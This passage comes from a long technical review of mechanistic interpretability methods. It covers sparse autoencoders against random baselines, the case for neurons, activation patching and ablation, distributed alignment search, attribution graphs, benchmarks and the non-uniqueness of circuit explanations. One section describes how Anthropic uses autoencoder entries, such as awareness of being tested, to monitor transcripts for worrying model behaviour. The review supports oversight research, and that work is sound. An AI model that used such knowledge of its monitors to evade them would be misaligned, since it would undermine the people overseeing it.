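The entries did differ between random and trained networks. In random networks, most were active on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure already present in the text. If so, the SAE describes that structure accurately, and the mistake is to conclude that the network learned it.

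Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder's weights at theirs. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity with their starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. The third version came close to normal SAEs on every test. For example, it scored 0.79 against their 0.85 for explained variance, and 0.88 against 0.90 for labels.

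These results are too weak to support Korznikov and colleagues' claim that random baselines match trained SAEs. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the third version could still learn a lot. The fully frozen versions are fairer controls, and they explained only about 0.6 of the variance. They were also worse at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. With frozen directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal SAE.

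On one test, though, even frozen directions did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single dictionary entry that best separated two groups of texts, for example by profession or sentiment, and both kinds of dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 entries, some will fit almost any concept by chance. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that a design that clearly beat the frozen versions would be better evidence of real features.

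### Labels for triggers and labels for effects

Most labels describe the passages on which an entry is active, not the entry's effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same entry in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed each time. If an entry had one fixed function, such as making "France" more likely, these changes would all point in roughly the same direction.

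They rarely did. Entries involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, were the most consistent, but even their effects usually spread over several directions. The effects of entries involved in operations on the prompt itself were mostly scattered. In one such task, the model was given a string of random words, then part of the string again, and had to supply the word that came next the first time.

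When an entry's effects on the output are scattered, a clear label is a poor guide to what will happen if someone strengthens or removes the entry, even if the model uses it. Scattered effects don't show that the entry is an artefact, though. An entry that helps copy a word ought to affect the output differently each time, because the word is different.

### The case for neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but found that it was not a natural unit for human understanding. In the study's small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

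Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against reading much into a single score.

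The argument against superposition comes mainly from image models. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Changing the architecture to help deep layers learn, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share that did to 99% to 100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds.

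On this view, many neurons that look polysemantic began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responded to two very different subjects, a program for cracking passwords called John the Ripper and the apostle credited with writing one of the Gospels, and in both cases it made the word "John" more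 likely. Its automatic label, based on what activates it, did not mention John.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Much depends on what counts as a concept. "John", for example, names both a hacking tool and an apostle, so it is one output but arguably two ideas.

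Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how well descriptions written by AI agents capture neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This resembles the test that random networks passed, so another result is more persuasive. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

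Neurons avoid several problems with SAEs. They are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no dictionary that changes with the random seed. Arora and colleagues also found that descriptions based on MLP neurons can be as sparse as those based on SAE entries.

But readable neurons do not by themselves explain complex behaviour. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to hold its loss to the same increase. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading 286,000 labels for a single token would take more than three days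 at one second each. The number also grew with model size in the three other families without experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

The same post found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. A narrow question involves far fewer neurons; for example, about 200 largely determine whether Llama chooses a singular or plural verb. Nobody has shown that so few neurons largely determine a long plan or a decision to deceive.

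testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field's original purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions written from a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not cover those situations, and even accurate descriptions of the parts leave open how they combine.

The two camps may also be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because it has to carry information from every layer, but overlap everywhere would create too much interference for the network to compute reliably. If so, neurons are good units for describing what an MLP does, but describing the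 residual stream would still require a method that finds directions.

### Discovery without unique units

An SAE can point researchers to something they had not thought to look for, even if a different SAE would have described it differently. Peng and others (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. Paulo and Belrose similarly call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. For discovery, a dictionary only needs to give researchers ideas they can check by other means, and an entry with no match in another SAE can do that as well as a shared one. But researchers can conclude little from a missing entry, because the concept might be rare, absorbed into another entry or present only under a different seed.

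Anthropic uses SAEs in roughly this way. When a transcript shows worrying behaviour, its researchers look for important entries active in it, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and use them to monitor other transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, report that the main practical difficulty is the number of active entries, which can range from thousands to millions even for a short transcript. Many of these entries are about syntax or particular words.

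They therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest entries of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest entry of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model judged which entries described a turn more completely, it chose the new SAE's 77% of the time. The new SAE's entries were worse for picking the right turn out of ten (74% compared with 95%), because ordinary entries often record specific words. The averages are not activations the model had at any one token, so the entries can be useful without being units the model computes with.

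## What circuits and interventions show, and what they miss

Knowing what a model's units respond to does not explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Ablation and patching can test a proposed circuit by changing the model's activations, so they give stronger evidence than a label or a correlation. However, a model with altered activations may not work the way the unaltered model does.

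### One pair of prompts, four claims

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". To find out whether a particular layer supplies the city, a researcher

1. runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the layer's activation;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome";
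3. runs the Colosseum prompt again, but puts the saved activation in place of the layer's own and lets the later layers compute as usual;
4. measures how far the difference between the scores has moved.

Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch has then moved the difference from −4 to 2, which is 6 out of a possible 8, or 75%.

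Ablation needs only the Eiffel Tower prompt. The researcher replaces the layer's activation with zeros, its average value, or its value on some other prompt, and measures how much the model's preference for "Paris" falls.

It is tempting to conclude from either experiment that the layer "stores" the fact, but that could mean at least four things:

- The information is present, so a probe could read the city from the activation.
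- The activation is necessary, so the model does worse without it.
- The activation is sufficient, so inserting it makes the model answer "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome". (The rest of the prompt still has to ask for a location.)
- The model normally uses it, so when nobody interferes, this activation is part of how the model arrives at "Paris".

Probes test the first claim, ablation tests the second, and patching tests the third. Researchers usually want to know whether the fourth is true, but each of the other three can be true even if the fourth is false.

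### When another part takes over

Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and head B adds 2, but only when A is missing:

| Heads running | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A lowers the score by only 1, although A supplied all 3 points. Ablating B has no effect. A researcher who removes one head at a time would therefore credit the two heads with 1 point in total, but removing both lowers the score by 3. Head B can produce most of the score by itself, yet it contributes nothing in a normal run.

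In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct contribution by converting its output straight into token scores. They also ablated each layer, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured how much the score of the model's top answer fell.

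For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would do, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. In the middle layers, such changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

Part of this came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top answer and lowered it less after the ablation. This differs from what a backup head does. Suppose head A adds 3 points and a later MLP always removes 2 of them. Ablating A again lowers the score by 1, but this time 1 is A's true net contribution. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure what the later layers do before and after the ablation.

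Earlier researchers had suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in this study developed them without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. If a part has a good backup, a search that ranks parts by the damage from removing them will rank it too low. The ranking is still informative, because the backups usually made up for only some of the damage.

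### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see whether the rest still does the task. The best-known example is a circuit that Wang and others found in GPT-2 Small for sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The circuit's score is

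recovered = 100% × (circuit's score for Mary − its score for John) / (the same difference for the full model)

Wang and others reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Scores were higher when they replaced the values passed along connections between components instead of each component's whole output. Scores were lower when they took the replacement values from a single other prompt instead of an average, or replaced values at every token position. The test that best matched the original hypothesis, which specified particular connections at particular positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

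The score even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and others averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got substantially higher scores. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

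These differences partly reflect different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit in advance. The transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another such input preserves the position information, so the circuit doesn't need the connection under that test. It does need the connection when the test replaces the value with zeros, because that destroys the information.

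An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and concluded that three automatic search methods fell short. All three were perfect when measured against the circuit for the kind of ablation they used, with connections ablated individually. The right ablation also depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A researcher should use zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and averages if that is taken for granted. The choice of ablation explains much of the spread in scores, so a figure like 87% is hard to interpret without the details of the ablation.

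### Patching a direction instead of a whole state

If concepts are directions in activation space, patching a whole layer is too coarse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a direction so that patching only the part of the activation along it gives the desired answer. If b is the activation on the prompt being changed, s is the activation on the other prompt, and d is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

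b + ((s − b)·d) d

Makelov and colleagues showed with a toy network that this can succeed for the wrong reason. The network has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though the third unit still holds 1 and the second has a value that no input could give it. This happens because the first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output.

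The team found a similar result in GPT-2 Small, where they trained a DAS direction in the layer 8 MLP to encode which name comes first in an IOI sentence. Wang and others had found no significant contribution from that MLP. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while patching the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

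In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that the output layer can't read lowered the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so a sound explanation would fail the test. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's top answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component that shifts the preference by half is still significant, because several components in a circuit often send the same signal.

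Wu and colleagues are right about the removal test. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps which direction is misleading and which is genuine. But the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on the removal test. If transferring everything the MLP computes does not move the answer in the intended direction, the 46.7% is poor evidence that the MLP normally supplies the position of the names. The MLP could contain two signals that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit would.

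### Where the extra effect comes from

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the two at 18,221 sites in six small language models, where a site is one part of a sentence at one layer. The direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them.

For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state provably add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without representing the concept more cleanly. DAS training normally keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select a part whose effect is counteracted by the rest of the state.

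In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect that swapping the entire review had on the answer, while patching only the DAS direction there produced 86%. When the researchers froze the attention patterns in later layers, nearly all of the extra effect disappeared. The direction had worked largely by making the last word attend more to the verb.

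They then changed only the training target, asking for an effect equal to that of the whole state instead of the largest possible one. Unsurprisingly, the learned directions had effects close to that target. The size of a learned effect therefore depends on the training target, so a larger effect alone isn't evidence of a better explanation. Makelov and colleagues' own successful example, a direction in the residual stream, also had a larger effect than the whole state, reducing GPT-2's preference for the right name by 140.7% compared with 123.6%. They supported that direction with other mechanistic evidence, which is stronger evidence than the 17-point difference.

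Patching the whole state is an easy way to check a learned direction, since it requires no training and only a few runs per pair of prompts. But the check misses the misleading direction in the toy network, where patching that direction and patching the whole hidden state both change the output by exactly 4.

More generally, interventions can create activations the model would never produce on its own. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions do this. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways, like the second unit in the toy network. Their remedy trains the intervention to keep activations close to normal ones, but it has only been tested in simple settings and doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Right Answer,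 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this distinction is hard to make because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there are no correct answers to test a detector against.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers have often edited a network to confirm that they found where it stores a fact. If patching suggests that a layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location, and changing that layer's weights makes the model place the tower in Rome, the two results seem to support each other.

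Hase and others (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing where patching locates facts with where edits succeed. They found that edits can work in layers where patching gives no sign that the fact is stored. A successful edit at the suggested layer therefore doesn't show that the layer was necessary, or even that it was the best place to edit. Edits would support the localisation only if they worked better where patching gives a stronger signal.

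Makelov and colleagues offer a partial explanation by showing that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple kind of weight edit. Such an edit can therefore activate a normally inactive route through an MLP, whether or not the fact was stored there. This may be enough to change the model's answer, but it reveals little about how the model produced the old one.

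### Attribution graphs

Patching requires researchers to choose which part of a model to test, and an attribution graph is meant to suggest candidates. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the graph for Dallas and Austin.

A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to stand in for a model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

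That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so the team makes a local version for each prompt. They record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at every layer and position, and add it back as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, at their values in the original run. The rescaling steps get the same treatment. With these fixed, one feature affects another in a simple linear way:

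input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the team keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. People then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

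The local replacement gives exactly the same output as the model because the error nodes make up every difference, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by changing features and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. They also made the same change in the local replacement and the real model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

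The interventions that support individual graphs, such as the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", are coarser. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They often suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which could itself produce unusual activations. Their technique also holds in place the activations before the chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output, which don't have this problem. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust either one to fit the results.

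### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention is the most serious gap. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Small models do this by finding a word that previously followed "Aunt", and an older method could identify that mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" beside the right option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

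Error nodes can hide just as much. When the team gave Claude a malware request with its letters scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what led Claude to refuse. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude confidently invented an answer about someone, a researcher would need to know why those features were off.

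Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model actually builds up the signal over several layers.

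Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is a judgment rather than a measured success rate. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Arora and colleagues later dealt with one of these gaps by building circuits from neurons, which use no transcoder and so need no error nodes. For attention, Ameisen and colleagues suggested scoring pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the mechanism may be spread across several heads.

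### Benchmarks

Common tests make methods easier to compare, though they don't remove these ambiguities. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding variables inside activations. On the circuit track, researchers submit either a ranking of the model's components or several circuits. The benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour and combines the results into one score, so researchers can't get a good score just by choosing a convenient size. Part of the test set is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

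A shared task later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective for finding circuits. This suggests that single rankings contain a good deal of noise. But Miller and colleagues' results still apply, since a circuit that scores well under one kind of ablation may score badly under another.

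On the track for variables, the score for most tasks is how often a patch produces the intended answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this score can hide excessive effects. If patching the whole state produces the intended answer every time, a direction that pushes the model three times as far gets the same perfect score.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also examined CausalGym, an older benchmark with 29 language tasks that scores the size of an intervention's effect. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state. But the released code swapped the token positions of the two prompts in 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, simple probes and differences between averages did about as well on those tasks as patching the whole state, and DAS still scored higher.

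CausalGym also scores each method after subtracting its score on a control task with arbitrary labels, to correct for methods that can produce almost any output. By that measure, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of the nine models.

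## When several explanations fit the same model

More than one circuit can pass every test a researcher sets. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence would allow only one value. In interpretability, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given criterion, such as reproducing the model's outputs.

Identifiability differs from faithfulness, because several competing explanations may all be faithful by the chosen measure. It also differs from stability across training runs, which sparse autoencoders often lack, because a search could return the same circuit every time even if a hundred other circuits fit equally well.

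### Two algorithms for one function

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes it as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same model. For example, suppose two small networks each have two hidden units, and a hidden unit outputs zero if its total is negative. The sum network subtracts twice the output of its A + B − 1 unit from the output of its A + B unit. The difference network adds the outputs of its A − B and B − A units.

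| A, B | Sum network: A + B | Sum network: A + B − 1 | Difference network: A − B | Difference network: B − A | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum network's hidden units have the same values when only A is 1 as when only B is 1, so they can't represent "A without B" as a separate step. The difference network's hidden units have the same values when A and B are both 0 as when both are 1, so they can't represent "A or B".

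Some ambiguity still remains. In the sum network, one can read the A + B unit as "A or B" and the A + B − 1 unit as "A and B". The output rule could then be "'A or B' is true and 'A and B' is false", or it could be "exactly one of 'A or B' and 'A and B' is true". The two rules differ only when "A and B" is true and "A or B" is false, which no input can produce. A researcher could force that state by setting the units to 0 and 1, but the network would then output −2, while the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 1.

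He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much internal evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. Any test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, then needs on average at least

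log(1/α) / D

trials. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

One study compared a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a chain that has no feedback but gives the same outputs at the delay tested. The outputs alone could not distinguish the two networks. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four took about four trials to reach the same odds. When two mechanisms differed only in unrecorded units, longer recordings did not help, but setting one of those units directly could distinguish them.

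### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They applied two strategies that researchers also use on larger models:

- "Where-then-what" finds a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs, then works out what each unit in it does.
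- "What-then-where" starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for units that behave like its intermediate steps when their values are swapped between inputs.

The where-then-what approach found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 different assignments of logic gates to its units. The what-then-where approach tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

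These counts include differences that hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only assign the same algorithm to different units. They list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, many of which differ only in the output gate, for the same reason that the two rules for the sum network differ. The finding that two different algorithms both passed a causal test in the same network is harder to dismiss.

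Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

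### When the mapping does the work

What-then-where relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of activation swaps between inputs that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

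Before swapping anything, researchers usually re-express the activations with an invertible function called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, the method that learns which direction to patch, uses a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction permits much more complicated maps, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five conditions:

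1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer has a different activation for each input, so it keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the map recover the input from the activation and compute what the algorithm would have computed. The third lets the inverse map return, after a swap, an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only supplies the information. The sum and difference networks violate the second condition because their hidden units merge two of the four inputs, which is why one could rule out an algorithm for each. Large language models probably meet this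 condition, since Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly do, ignoring rounding.

They also tested the problem in practice, on the task of completing "John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Their candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the alignment map, it scored 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves its task. When the map was restricted to rotations, the score was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

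### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This is reasonable if the model represents the variable along straight directions, but it will miss a variable represented another way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that simple linear maps can also mislead, because they can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like a variable in the proposed algorithm. With a linear map more flexible than a rotation, the subject's gender could appear to control whether a verb was singular or plural.

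Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did poorly when the names were new as well. A map that captured how the model keeps track of names should also work on new ones, so this test is good at detecting maps that have memorized their answers. But it can't settle the XOR case, because XOR has only four inputs and the competing explanations already fit all of them.

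### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps uniqueness doesn't matter if all the explanations support the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the same names task, penalizing overlap with circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every answer right when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Across 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

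Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique mechanism. Yet the 11 shared connections alone got over 90% of the answers right, and three of them got 86.7%, so this small overlap accounted for most of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is indispensable, because removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two cut it to about 31%. Their better evidence is that they found sparse circuits that worked without any of the three when they treated the task's two sentence patterns separately.

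Circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. Although the circuits looked specialized for common or rare tokens, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The apparent specialization seems to come from how the search selects among largely interchangeable connections.

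Alternative explanations are not always easy to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit's connections from four models and repeated the search, but found no compact replacement that worked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

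Researchers can also make claims that hold whichever circuit they prefer, such as "some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer". He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and the number of interventions needed fell within their preregistered range in 89% of cases.

Explanations that predict the same outputs can still predict different results under intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model whose input X is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the outputs, and so does one with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts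 0. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every intervention.

Either small circuit is enough to predict outputs, but switching the behaviour off requires knowing about both nodes. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal the second pathway.

Some researchers want more from an explanation than useful predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's learned internal structure contains an explanation of its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons* replies that this view makes identifiability more important, because anyone looking for the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

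### Null models and uncertainty

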